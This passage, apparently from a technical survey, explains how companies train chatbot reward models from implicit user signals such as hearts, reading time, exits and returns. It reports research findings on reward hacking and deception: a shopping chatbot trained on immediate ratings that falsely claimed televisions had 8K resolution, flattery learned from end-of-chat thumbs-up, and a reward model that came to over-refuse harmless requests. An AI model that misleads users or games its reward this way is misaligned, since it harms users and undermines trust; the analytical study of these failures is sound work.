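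Wang and colleagues noticed that regretted clicks had a higher loss early in training, probably because the articles resembled ones that the same users ignored. The difference later disappeared as the recommender memorised the noise. They based two methods on this pattern. The first drops the positive examples with the highest loss, gradually increasing the share dropped from zero to a fixed level. The second keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a weight, which for positive examples is the predicted probability raised to a small power. With a power of 0.2, a click with a predicted probability of 0.9 keeps 98% of its weight, while one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 40%. Dropping examples improved three recommenders by 5% to 13% on average.

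However, correct but unusual examples can also have a high loss. In an analysis of book purchases, only about 10% of the examples that the first method dropped were noise, roughly twice the share expected from random deletion. *Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation* (2024) notes that hard examples are valuable for training and that clean examples do not have a low loss in every round. It therefore uses the average loss over time and tries to keep the hard examples. *Hard vs. Noise* (2025) finds that methods that rely on prediction scores also confuse hard examples with noise.

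For a chatbot, this could remove the most useful feedback. Suppose a reward model has learned that people dislike being contradicted, and a user sends a heart to a reply that corrected their mistake. The loss is high because the heart is unexpected, and a filter that deletes it removes evidence that the reward model was wrong. The method also doesn't address silence, since Wang and colleagues looked only for false positives.

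Wang, Feng and colleagues later added a small number of explicit ratings (*Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback*, 2021), training on them either before or after the loss-based step. This improved the recommendations further, which fits CleanRM's finding that a few reliable labels help.

### Natural endings

Every conversation ends, so a company that counts leaving as failure gives each conversation at least one negative label. The label usually falls on the last reply, which may have been a goodbye or the answer the user wanted. Kaon AI therefore separates natural endings from abrupt ones in three steps.

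First, it looks for signs that the conversation was complete: a farewell, a resolution of the story, or a goal the user reached. Next, it compares clicks, scrolling and time on screen with how actively the user was taking part, to remove time when the app was open in the background, implausibly long visits and people who were barely using the app. Finally, it labels only abrupt exits as negative, though Kaon does not describe natural endings as successes.

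Kaon also filters reading times. Because a 20-second pause may be ordinary for a slow reader but unusually long for a fast one, it recommends comparing a reading time with the same user's other times, ideally within the same session, and adding some absolute limits.

Kaon gives no accuracy figures for its detector, and moderate accuracy may not be enough. If 800 of 1,000 exits are natural and 200 are abrupt, a detector that recognises 80% of the natural endings would still label 160 of them as failures. If it also identifies 90% of the abrupt exits, it would correctly label 180 as failures, so 160 of the 340 failure labels, or 47%, would be wrong.

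Some exits are ambiguous even to a person. Kaon mentions users who leave to take a phone call. They don't say goodbye, and they may look the same in the logs as users who lost interest. If they continue the same story an hour later, the exit was probably harmless, but the company has to wait to find out. The rule also gives the policy an incentive to wrap up the story or say goodbye before the user leaves, since doing so can avoid a penalty.

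### Four biases in Meta's user-signal models

Nie and colleagues found four biases in the reward models they trained on user signals, and cleaning the data helps with some more than others.

The easiest bias to correct is the unequal ratio of positive to negative reactions in different types of conversation. If romantic role-play received nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down and image generation received equal numbers, engineers could count each thumbs-down in role-play nine times. The type of conversation would then no longer predict the reaction. But the same problem may remain within a category, for instance if some characters attract more generous users than others.

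People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the reward model learns to favour pleasantries. Nie and colleagues connect this to the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. A company could find closing messages with the same kind of detector it uses for natural endings, then remove the reactions to them or give those reactions less weight. But a thumbs-up at the end may be the user's verdict on the whole conversation, in which case removing it would discard some of the best evidence in the log.

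Delayed reactions are harder to deal with because the label is missing. If a useful clarifying question never received a thumbs-up, deleting rows cannot supply one. ImplicitRM could in principle learn that people seldom react to questions, but the log alone cannot show whether they dislike the questions or just don't react to them. Clean labels for a sample of clarifying questions would help, as would judging each question by how the next few turns went.

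Cleaning the log helps least with bias from the user's mood in earlier turns. Nie and colleagues' models relied too much on whether the user already seemed satisfied and too little on the latest reply. Happy users really do react more positively, so no row in the log is wrong and there is nothing to delete. Kaon AI had the same problem with a reward model based on reading speed. If the user was highly engaged in the first half of a session, the model tended to give later replies high scores even as they got worse. To fix this, Kaon trained on pairs of replies from the same session.

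Earlier turns can also affect the policy without going through the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so the model could not reward them. The policy's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because language models imitate the style of the conversation so far. Meta therefore also cleans the conversations it uses as prompts when training the policy.

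## Horizon labels: how long after a reply its effect is judged

A cleaned log records what users did after a reply, but the company still has to decide how long to watch before judging the reply. A plot twist, for example, can please the reader at once but ruin the story ten turns later. A horizon label includes this window, as in "the user wrote back within ten minutes" or "the user was active on day seven", and one reply can have several such labels.

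### One reply, four labels

Suppose someone is reading a mystery in an interactive-fiction app. At 21:00 on Monday, the chatbot reveals the murderer in a dramatic scene, far too early. The user replies excitedly, finds nothing left to solve, and closes the app at 21:10 without saying goodbye. They start a new story on Wednesday and are still using the app the following Monday.

| Horizon | Question | When the answer is final | Label |
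|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn | Did the user write back within ten minutes? | Monday, 21:10 at the latest | 1 |
| Session | Did the session avoid an abrupt exit? | Monday, 21:40, if half an hour of silence ends a session | 0 |
| Six hours | Did the user start a new session within six hours of leaving? | Tuesday, 03:10 | 0 |
| Seven days | Was the user active on day seven? | End of the following Monday | 1 |

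All four labels are correct. The scene was exciting, it cut the story short, and one disappointing evening did not drive the user away. The six-hour label is the least informative because most of its window fell at night. A reward model trained on it could learn to give lower scores to replies that contain "good night", because people sleep after them.

Merging the labels into one score loses most of this information. Another reply might go unanswered for twelve minutes while the user makes tea. The session then continues happily, the user returns three hours after it ends, and by day seven they have left the app for good. The labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the opposite of those for the early reveal at every horizon, but both replies average 0.5.

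A merged score also favours the short term more than its weights suggest. If a session has 20 replies, all 20 share the same six-hour and seven-day labels, because the user either came back or did not. Any difference in score between two of those replies therefore comes from the shorter windows. Even if a company gave day-seven activity half the total weight, the score would still rank replies within each session entirely by users' immediate reactions.

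Kaon AI stores separate verdicts for the current turn, five turns later and the session. Its sample record also holds the time, the reading speed, the number of further turns and whether the user returned the next day. When Kaon combines rewards for training, it weights them by elapsed time instead of the number of turns, and treats effects within a session differently from effects across sessions.

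The later verdicts in such a record are weaker evidence than the immediate one. A user can compare two replies side by side but can continue the conversation from only one of them. To decide which reply would have led to a better conversation five turns later, the company has to compare different stretches of conversation and hope they are otherwise alike.

### How often early and late verdicts differ

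Longer windows are worth using only if they often change how a reply is judged. For text that people copy or accept, how often they do depends on the task. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) tracked AI-written text from insertion to the finished essay or program. Writers deleted 7.2% of the characters that came from the AI, compared with 9.6% of those they had typed themselves. Programmers discarded 62.2% of the autocomplete suggestions they had accepted and 81.1% of the code passages they had copied from a chat.

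An immediate label is mostly right for prose and mostly wrong for code if the test is survival in the final version. But survival is an imperfect test too, since discarded code may have shown the programmer how to solve the problem, and a paragraph may survive because nobody reread it.

GitHub evaluates its coding assistant over more than one time window. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports recurring engagement and ARC, a measure of how much accepted text programmers keep, after 30 seconds and after five minutes. When the team removed a 200-millisecond delay before suggestions, ARC fell 2.8% at 30 seconds and 3.1% at five minutes, while engagement rose 0.8%. The margins of error were more than 11 percentage points for ARC and 6 for engagement, so the test could not have detected a moderate difference between the horizons.

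Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, examined what happens when a model trains on judgments made too early. They simulated a shop in which the chatbot knew the features of every product and the customer knew only what the chatbot said. A language model played the customer and judged pairs of conversations. To train one version of the chatbot, it judged them immediately after the customer's decision, and to train the other, it judged them after learning from a simulation whether the purchase met the customer's needs.

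Training on immediate verdicts raised the chatbot's ratings while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate verdicts said that two of them did, while the one trained on later verdicts said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots trained in these ways.

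| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on later verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on choosing to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The early ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. According to Liang and colleagues, this is because a rating given before the outcome is known reflects the user's expectations. The chatbot can raise those by exaggerating, but it cannot improve the product itself, such as a television's resolution.

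The difference is unusually clear in the shop because the researchers assigned buyers their needs, had the trained chatbots generate their answers in advance, and told buyers the outcome right after their first rating. With a story or advice about a friendship, there is no comparable moment when the user finds out whether the reply was good. The events a company can log, such as a return to the app, are also much vaguer evidence than finding out that a television has the wrong screen.

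In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in everyday use. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate answers from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini right after a conversation, and again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation. They rated 71 conversations twice, 44 hours apart on average.

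Trust ratings changed in 40 of these conversations and fell in 32 of those 40. Relevance ratings changed in 54 and fell in 36. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five qualities tested, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were decreases, but this result was not significant, probably because the test counted participants instead of ratings.

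The interviews are more informative, showing that people revised their ratings because they had learned something. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy described by ChatGPT, then learned that it was no longer in force. Others changed their minds after running the code or trying the idea. A longer window therefore helps most when users have a chance to find out whether the reply was any good.

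Asking people what they prefer can mislead even when success is easy to check. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues had 126 people answer multi-step questions using plans written by language models. They collected 4,388 attempts and 5,584 comparisons between plans, and concluded that training models on preferences is misaligned with what helps users. Some effects are also far too slow for any label discussed here to capture. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) concerns losses such as fading skills, which a user could suffer while still returning to the app every day.

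### Outcomes that are still open

A practical drawback of long windows is that many outcomes are still unknown when training begins. Suppose 1,000 users receive a reply and 300 return within seven days, but only 150 of them have returned by the end of day two. At that point the other 850 users are censored, meaning their seven-day outcomes aren't known yet. If an engineer labels them all 0, the reward model learns a return rate of 15% when the real rate is 30%.

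Deleting the users who have not returned yet causes the opposite error, because the recent rows that remain are all positive. If the training set also includes 1,000 older rows with 300 returns, it has 450 returns in 1,150 rows, a rate of 39%. To avoid both errors, engineers have to select rows by age, whether or not the user has returned.

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) train a classifier at Meta to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. They use only rows for which the full six hours have passed, so the newest usable row is six hours old. With a seven-day label, it would be a week old. That delay might be acceptable for Meta's AI characters, which received a new version about once a month, but Kaon ran seven fine-tuning experiments in two days.

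A company that can't wait can model the delay instead. Olivier Chapelle published an influential model of this kind in 2014 for online advertising, where a purchase may follow a click by days or weeks. Applied to the example, it needs two quantities: p, the probability that a user returns within seven days, and F(e), the share of those returns that happen in the first e days. The probability that a user has not returned after e days is:

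1 − p · F(e)

With p = 0.3 and F(2) = 0.5, this is 0.85, which matches the 850 silent users in the log. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one of them will still return is:

p · (1 − F(e)) / (1 − p · F(e)) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18

The silent row therefore counts as 0.18 of a return instead of zero. ImplicitRM similarly allows for more than one explanation when a user doesn't copy a reply. A company can check its estimates of delay by waiting, but it may never learn whether a silent reader liked a reply.

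The method's weakness is that F comes from older rows, which older policies produced. Suppose a new policy ends every session on a cliffhanger. Only 20% of users return within seven days, but three quarters of those who return do so in the first two days. On day two the log again shows 15%. Under the old F, that is half of the eventual returns, so the model still estimates 30%, although the share of users who return has fallen by a third.

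### Short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes

Another way to save time is to find a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the late outcome. In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early measures into one forecast. Analysts first fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures, using old data that contain both. They then apply the model to each user in a new experiment and compare the average forecasts for the treatment and control groups.

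For example, suppose 40% of users in the old data whose first conversation passed ten turns returned in the second week, compared with 20% of the others. Under the current policy, half of all users pass ten turns, so the forecast return rate is 30%. If a new policy raises the share of users who pass ten turns to 60%, the forecast rises to 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%.

The forecast is correct only if the surrogate captures the policy's whole effect, meaning that once analysts know how long a user's conversation was, knowing which policy the user had doesn't help them predict whether that user returned. The relationship between the early measures and the late outcome must also be the same as in the old data. Both conditions fail if the new policy lengthens conversations by misunderstanding requests. If the return rate after long conversations falls to 35%, the actual overall rate is 0.6 × 35%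 + 0.4 × 20% = 29%, which is a loss of one point instead of the two-point gain the index predicted.

Adding measures can help. An index that included repeated requests and abrupt exits might have detected the frustration. But analysts can account only for the routes they have thought of and can measure, and a policy trained to raise the index may use others.

Companies can test a surrogate on past experiments. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) compared a short-term measure of search success with the number of sessions per user in 12 live experiments. The two agreed in seven experiments and disagreed in one, and the result was unclear in the other four. If agreement were a coin toss, seven or more out of eight would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the measure probably carries some information about later use. But eight clear cases are too few to estimate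 how often it would be wrong. The search team uses it alongside older measures and has specialists examine individual experiments.

Li and colleagues faced a similar gap. Their classifier predicts returns within six hours, but Meta judges its experiments on engagement over seven days. They examined 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests run after they had finalized their method. The classifier's raw score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of them. A composite forecast, which used earlier experiments to translate such scores into seven-day effects, never pointed in the wrong direction, but it missed some effects and predicted others that the tests did not confirm.

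### Which of twenty turns caused the departure

Even a perfect long-term label applies to a whole conversation, while the policy learns from individual replies. If a user quits after turn 20, the training code needs a rule for which replies to penalise. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

When a story has gone wrong by turn 20, blaming only that turn misses a mistake at turn 8 that slowly ruined the story, while blaming all 20 turns equally penalises 19 replies that may have been fine. Kaon warns that a policy trained with blame spread this widely becomes overcautious and avoids advancing the plot.

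Kaon tries to find the turning points. For a failure at turn t, it gives each earlier turn t′ a weight, which in slightly tidied notation is:

w(t, t′) = exp(−η · d(t′)) · 1[break(t′) > δ]

Here d(t′) is the drift, or how far the state of the conversation moved at turn t′, measured as a distance between embeddings. The score break(t′) measures how badly the turn broke consistency, for instance by changing a character's personality or contradicting an earlier promise. The last factor is 1 if that score exceeds the threshold δ and 0 otherwise. The constant η controls how strongly drift affects the weight.

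The formula contradicts Kaon's description. Kaon says that only turns with both large drift and a break receive substantial blame, but exp(−η · d) shrinks as drift grows. Suppose η is 1 and a story has two breaks. At turn 8, a character forgets that her brother is dead, with a drift of 2, and at turn 15 she gets the colour of a door wrong, with a drift of 0.2. The weights are 0.14 for the brother and 0.82 for the door. Replacing the first factor with 1 − exp(−η · d) would give 0.86 and 0.18, which fits the description. The published formula may be a misprint, but anyone who copied it would blame the wrong turns.

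Kaon also calls the weighting "decay-weighted", which normally means that blame fades with distance, but the formula has no term for the number of turns between t′ and t. Distance matters only through a cutoff in the Chinese version of the post, which limits t′ to the last n turns without giving n. The size of n is important because Kaon's reward is meant to detect whether a promise made at turn 5 has been kept by turn 15, and a five-turn window would exclude the promise.

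Gradual failures are a bigger problem. If each reply is slightly duller than the last but none breaks consistency, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the departure. Yet Kaon concludes that failure is usually gradual and rarely caused by one bad reply. Unkept promises in the story are similarly difficult because there may be no single turn at which the policy broke them. Kaon publishes no test of the formula separate from the rest of its system.

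Li and colleagues also look for decisive turns, but they use them to choose test cases. A language model reads a whole conversation and rates each turn by how much the next reply could change the user's progress. Repairing a misunderstanding rates high, while answering a greeting rates low. They acknowledge that a model that has seen how the conversation went may favour turning points obvious only in hindsight. The same bias could affect any method that looks for replies at fault after the user has left.

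An experiment would give stronger evidence. The company could generate several replies at one point in a conversation, send one at random, repeat this in many conversations, and compare how they end. If users left more often after some kinds of reply than others, that difference would be an effect of that turn. The experiment would need a lot of traffic, because one reply among 20 probably has a small effect on whether someone stays.

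### Kaon's experiment with time-based rewards

Kaon reported gains in messages and retention from a live experiment that tested several of these ideas together. The company added three signals to its reward: denoised reading time, whether the user continued the conversation, and whether they returned. It also adjusted for reply length and added safeguards against padding, so that the policy could not earn reward just by writing more.

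| Metric | Lift | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | +22.7% | ±1.6 |
| Time spent chatting | +22.5% | ±1.4 |
| Drop-off rate | −10.3% | ±3.1 |
| New users active on day one | +5.9% | ±2.3 |
| New users active on day three | +9.2% | ±3.3 |
| New users active on day seven | +14.6% | ±3.9 |

The increase in messages is the least surprising result, because the policy was rewarded for continuing the conversation. Retention is a better test, since a policy can lengthen a session without giving users a reason to return a week later. A lift of 14.6% with a margin of 3.9 is hard to attribute to chance.

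The retention lifts are relative changes, so their growth from day one to day seven could come from the shrinking number of users who remain rather than from a growing benefit. Suppose that without the new reward, 40% of new users were active on day one, 25% on day three and 15% on day seven. The lifts would then be 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2 percentage points, so the new policy would have kept about the same number of extra users active on each of those days.

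Kaon does not disclose the sample size, but the margin of error allows a rough estimate. If 15% of new users are normally active on day seven and the margins are 95% intervals, each group had roughly 30,000 new users. That is enough to measure a lift of this size, but it is a small sample for an app with millions of daily users.

The old policy Kaon used as its baseline matters more. If that policy had been trained on annotators' preferences for single replies, the experiment would support Kaon's case for longer horizons. If it had received little training, part of the lift could have come from ordinary improvements in quality. Kaon also calls the experiment "representative" without saying how many others it ran or what their results were.

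Even a fair comparison would not show which horizon helped. Reading time and continuation, which are available within minutes, may have produced the whole gain in retention. The return signal, which takes much longer to arrive and is hard to attribute to a particular reply, may have added nothing. Kaon could test this by training two policies that differ only in whether the reward includes returns, then comparing how many new users of each are active on day seven.

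## Training the reward model on cleaned and labelled logs

Once the log has clean labels with known time windows, engineers train a reward model to predict those labels. They must first choose the form of the prediction, which determines what the model's scores mean.

| Method | One training example | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Event prediction | One reply, and whether the user sent a heart | The probability of a heart |
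| Ranking pairs | Two replies, and which one did better | Nothing alone, since only differences count |
| Ordinal regression | One reply, and a grade from 1 to 4 | The average grade to expect |

### Predicting hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained P[Love] on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score.

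Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations from after the training period, which matters because reward models tend to lose accuracy on later data. The model scored a reply that received a heart higher than one that did not 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85). Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). However, it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

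The two replies in this test come from different conversations, so part of P[Love]'s 85% may come from identifying conversations in which people send hearts. Training a policy instead requires choosing between replies to the same message. Han and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset of paired replies to test whether a model can learn this from event prediction. They randomly discarded one reply from each pair and labelled the other 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply in new pairs than one trained on intact pairs with the pairwise loss.

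The test was easier than a real log, though. Because the researchers chose at random which reply to keep, every conversation was equally likely to get a 1 or a 0, and the model could not lower its loss by using the conversation alone. On Meta AI, a user who is saying goodbye is more likely to send a heart whatever the reply, so training without pairs probably reduces performance by more than 3% on real logs.

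### Correcting for the extra hearts

Replies with a heart make up 10% of P[Love]'s training data but only about 0.1% of messages in live use. Raising their share saves computing, because training on 100,000 hearts at their natural rate would mean including about 100 million messages, but it probably does not improve the ranking of replies. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), which reviews methods for rebalancing data, describes several studies in which rebalancing generally failed to raise AUROC and made predicted probabilities too high. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) balanced five datasets by discarding common cases. AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.839, and the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew from 5 to 19 percentage points. Part of that growth came from a dataset in which balancing left only about 50 training examples, a problem Meta would not have.

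The odds of a heart are 1 to 9 in the training data and 1 to 999 in live use, so the standard correction divides the predicted odds by 111 and turns a score of 0.5 into about 0.9%. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the general formula:

p = γπ₀ / (1 − γ + γπ₀)

Here γ is the model's output, p is the corrected probability, and π₀ is the fraction of common cases kept for each rare case kept (1/111 in this example). Since the raw score u is the log of the odds, engineers can get the same result by subtracting 4.71 from u.

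The correction preserves the ranking of individual replies, but it can reverse the ranking of two policies by average score. Suppose policy A writes ten replies that each score 12%, while policy B writes nine that score 1% and one that scores 90%. The averages are 12% and 9.9%, so A looks better. After correction, each of A's replies has a 0.12% chance of a heart. Nine of B's have a 0.009% chance and the tenth has a 7.5% chance, for an average of 0.76%, so B would get about six times as many hearts as A.

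Han and colleagues compare policies by their average scores. Their published averages, from 0.022 to 0.029, are more than 20 times the live rate of hearts, so they are apparently uncorrected. The lack of correction seems to have done little harm for the ten versions they examined, since the correlation with live results was 0.95. It could matter more for a policy that occasionally writes something people love.

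The formula also assumes that the model is exactly right about its own training data. Small errors near the top of the scale become large ones, because the formula turns a score of 99% into 47% and 99.9% into 90%. It is safer to fit a second, very small model on a sample of ordinary traffic to convert scores into observed frequencies. Engineers often use a logistic regression, a method known as Platt scaling. Phelps and colleagues prove that if the regression takes probabilities as its input, it cannot properly correct even a perfect model, and that using log-odds solves this problem. For P[Love], engineers would therefore use u instead of σ(u).

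### Pairs from the same session

Corrected probabilities still depend on both the quality of a reply and the mood of the user who received it. Kaon AI tried to separate the two by comparing replies within one session. In its example of a 20-turn conversation, the user reads the reply at turn 10 quickly and the conversation then gets worse, but they read the reply at turn 20 slowly and stay engaged. The two replies form a training pair, with the reply at turn 20 as the preferred one.

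Both replies went to the same person and came from the same character, so differences in reading habits or in the character's appeal cannot explain the result. Kaon adds that the preceding context is the same, but the two replies share only the first nine turns. The reply at turn 20 answers a different message, later in the story, from someone who has since read ten more replies. If the user asked for a summary at turn 10 and a duel at turn 20, the difference in requests may explain the slower reading.

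If later replies win most of the pairs, the reward model can also reduce its loss by giving higher scores to any reply that follows a long conversation. Engineers can prevent this by selecting pairs so that the later reply wins half the time. They cannot do much about users who leave at turn 3 because of a terrible reply, since those sessions contain almost nothing to compare it with.

Kaon reports that same-session pairs raised D7 retention by 2.3%, but gives no margin of error. The separate experiment that produced the 14.6% lift had a margin of 3.9 percentage points for D7 retention, so a test of similar size could not distinguish a 2.3% lift from zero. Kaon also reports that the reward model's offline win rate improved, but gives no figure.

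### Pairs from regeneration

When a user regenerates a reply, Kaon treats the first version as weak evidence of a bad reply. If the user reads on or continues the conversation after a later version, Kaon treats that version as stronger evidence of a good reply. These pairs are cleaner than same-session pairs because both versions answer the same request at the same point in the story.

However, regeneration pairs exist only where a user was dissatisfied or cared enough to try again. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, on the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports that users regenerate mostly at turning points, such as a confession of love, to get the moment exactly right, so the first version may have been good. A reward model trained on such pairs would also learn much more about these moments than about ordinary turns.

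If most users regenerate only after a bad reply, the pairs contrast bad replies with acceptable ones and contain little evidence about what makes a good reply excellent. The app can also bias the pairs if it uses a higher randomness setting for second attempts. The winners will then be more random on average, and the reward model may learn to score randomness higher.

Kaon recommends scoring the pairs with an existing reward model and filtering them before training the policy on them. Filtering removes logging errors but can also remove the cases where users disagreed with the reward model, which are the ones it could learn most from.

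An experiment avoids these selection problems. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) generated pairs of answers, showed each answer to a different group of users and labelled the one with the higher click rate as the winner. This works when many people can see the same text, but a private conversation has only one reader. A chatbot company can approximate the experiment by offering that reader two replies at once, as Kaon does when it tests fine-tuned models.

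### Grades from the user's next message

Hearts and pairs reduce the user's reaction to two possibilities, although "thanks, that solved it" is stronger evidence of satisfaction than a related follow-up question. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) kept these differences by grading replies. It took English and Chinese conversations from WildChat, removed those that needed images, tools or outside documents, and built the training set in four steps.

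1. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each user's next message and put it in one of five classes: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement or satisfaction. In an early sample of 10,000 messages with three broader classes, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.
2. A neutral message became positive if it resembled a positive message within two turns of it. This added about 12,000 examples. The researchers checked 20 cases and found that the rule worked in 90% of them.
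3. The language model looked for complaints about refusals that were in fact justified, and fixed 572 such labels.
4. The researchers discarded the remaining neutral messages, leaving 186,000 examples with grades from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

For each reply, the reward model predicts the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the binary cross-entropy of the three predictions, and the score is:

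R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The score assumes the grades are evenly spaced, although the loss does not. A reply that half of users reject and half love scores 2.5, and so does a reply that half of users correct and the other half follow up on with interest.

Peng and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with eight conventional reward models on tests that involve choosing the better reply.

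| Test | What it measures | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | General quality and safety | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard level | Correctness when style is misleading | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human part | Agreement with people's preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness part | Correctness of answers | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | Difficult questions with checkable answers | 66.0% | 70.2% |

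These are good results for a model trained without annotators' comparisons. The model learned from users' reactions, so it is odd that it did best at resisting misleading style but did not lead in predicting people's preferences. Peng and colleagues suggest that this happened because users complain about long, incorrect answers. Another possible explanation is that the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the reply itself, and grade it as positive or rejected, when the user's message was unclear. Some of the "user feedback" is therefore a language model's opinion, and the paper does not report how much.

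With the 572 fixed labels, only 0.3% of the data, a 4-billion-parameter version preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of tests, up from 28.5% without them. But the share of harmless requests for which it preferred an answer to a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Meta's attempt to delete such examples with a small classifier had barely helped, so correcting the labels with a strong model may be better, provided someone checks for excessive refusals afterwards.

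Models also performed better when the same amount of training feedback came from ten times as many people. A company with a few very active users should probably limit how many examples each of them contributes.

Peng and colleagues argue that graded labels make scores comparable between prompts. Pairwise training does cause problems with such comparisons. Nie and colleagues found that their preference model gave lower scores in longer conversations, so when they selected prompts with low average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic ones. On 948 held-out replies to different messages, Peng and colleagues' model, WildReward, was better than conventional models at scoring well-received replies above badly received ones. But WildReward also had the advantage of training on WildChat, and its training and test labels came from the same process. To isolate the effect of the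 grades, researchers would have to train a model on the same data with only two labels.

Meta's experiment with Anthropic's pairs shows that a binary classifier such as P[Love] can rank replies, at least when the conversation does not predict the label. Peng and colleagues go too far in claiming that it cannot, but their own model is useful for training. They used it to choose the better and worse of several replies, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those choices. The Llama model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model. They did not test the result on live users.

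### Combining annotators, reactions and time

A company usually has several reward models and must decide how much influence each should have. Nie and colleagues rely mainly on annotators' comparisons. Their preference model has 70 billion parameters, while most of their user-signal models have 8 billion, which was enough to fit the signals.

The researchers train the preference model in two forms. One scores a single reply and supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. The other compares two replies and predicts which is better. Both are used to help evaluate new policies, so a policy that exploits a weakness in one may still score poorly on the other. Before training, they filter out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, since the models might learn to predict preferences from these features.

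The user-signal models help choose examples for fine-tuning. The system writes several replies to a prompt, ranks them and keeps the best if its score is high enough. A faulty score therefore adds only one poor example to the training set, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy could exploit the same mistake thousands of times.

Han and colleagues instead gave P[Love] its own prompts and a fixed weight in training, and trained helpfulness and safety on other prompts. A reply to one of P[Love]'s prompts could therefore get a high reward without being helpful. They suggest a stricter rule for future work, in which hearts would count only if the helpfulness score is high.

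Kaon AI applies a similar rule to time. It multiplies the reward for time by a quality gate:

gate = σ(q − q₀) · penalty

The score q measures information density, variety and progress in the story, q₀ is the quality threshold, and the penalty reduces the reward for repetitive or formulaic replies. Kaon says that time counts only above the threshold, but the logistic function makes the change gradual. Before the penalty, time counts at 88% if q is 2 above the threshold, 50% at the threshold and 12% if q is 2 below it. A reply 2 below the threshold that holds the user for 100 seconds would then get a reward of 12, and one 2 above it that holds them for 10 seconds would get 8.8. If q runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the logistic factor only varies between 0.38 and 0.62, so low quality hardly limits the reward for time. Kaon does not give the scale of q, though it does correct for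 reply length.

Before training, MiniMax discards every signal attached to a reply that fails a basic quality standard, even if the user enjoyed it, as people sometimes enjoy text that is broken but funny. Its signals come from annotators who use the app as customers would, so its account does not show how well the method works on ordinary logs. Both companies depend on a measure of quality that does not come from engagement, and if that measure is wrong, the gate or filter will reward the wrong replies.

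### Testing a reward model on noisy labels

The labels in a company's logs are a poor standard for testing which reward model is best. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, training raised accuracy on unanimous verdicts from 67% to about 71% but barely changed accuracy on single annotators' verdicts.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If a fraction e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a appears to have an accuracy of:

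a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The measured improvement is therefore the true improvement multiplied by 1 − 2e. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a gain of four points looks like two, and the company needs about four times as many test examples to detect it. If 40% are wrong, the same gain looks like 0.8 points and takes about 25 times as many examples to detect. Unanimous pairs are probably also easier to judge, which would explain some of the difference.

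Training on single verdicts did little harm, though Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. A company could therefore spend its annotation budget on a small, reliable test set and train on cheaper labels. A test set of about a thousand pairs is enough to distinguish 67% accuracy from 71%.

Systematic noise can make a bad reward model look good. If users react to goodbyes with hearts in both the training logs and the test logs, a model that learns to reward goodbyes will do better on the test. P[Love]'s 85% measures how well it predicts hearts. To find out whether it also identifies good replies, Meta would need test labels from another source, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether the reply had helped them.

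## Updating the policy against the reward model

Once the reward model is trained, engineers can use it to update the chatbot's policy. This is risky because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of replies that the reward model cannot judge reliably.

### How one update works

For its AI characters, Meta uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats five steps.

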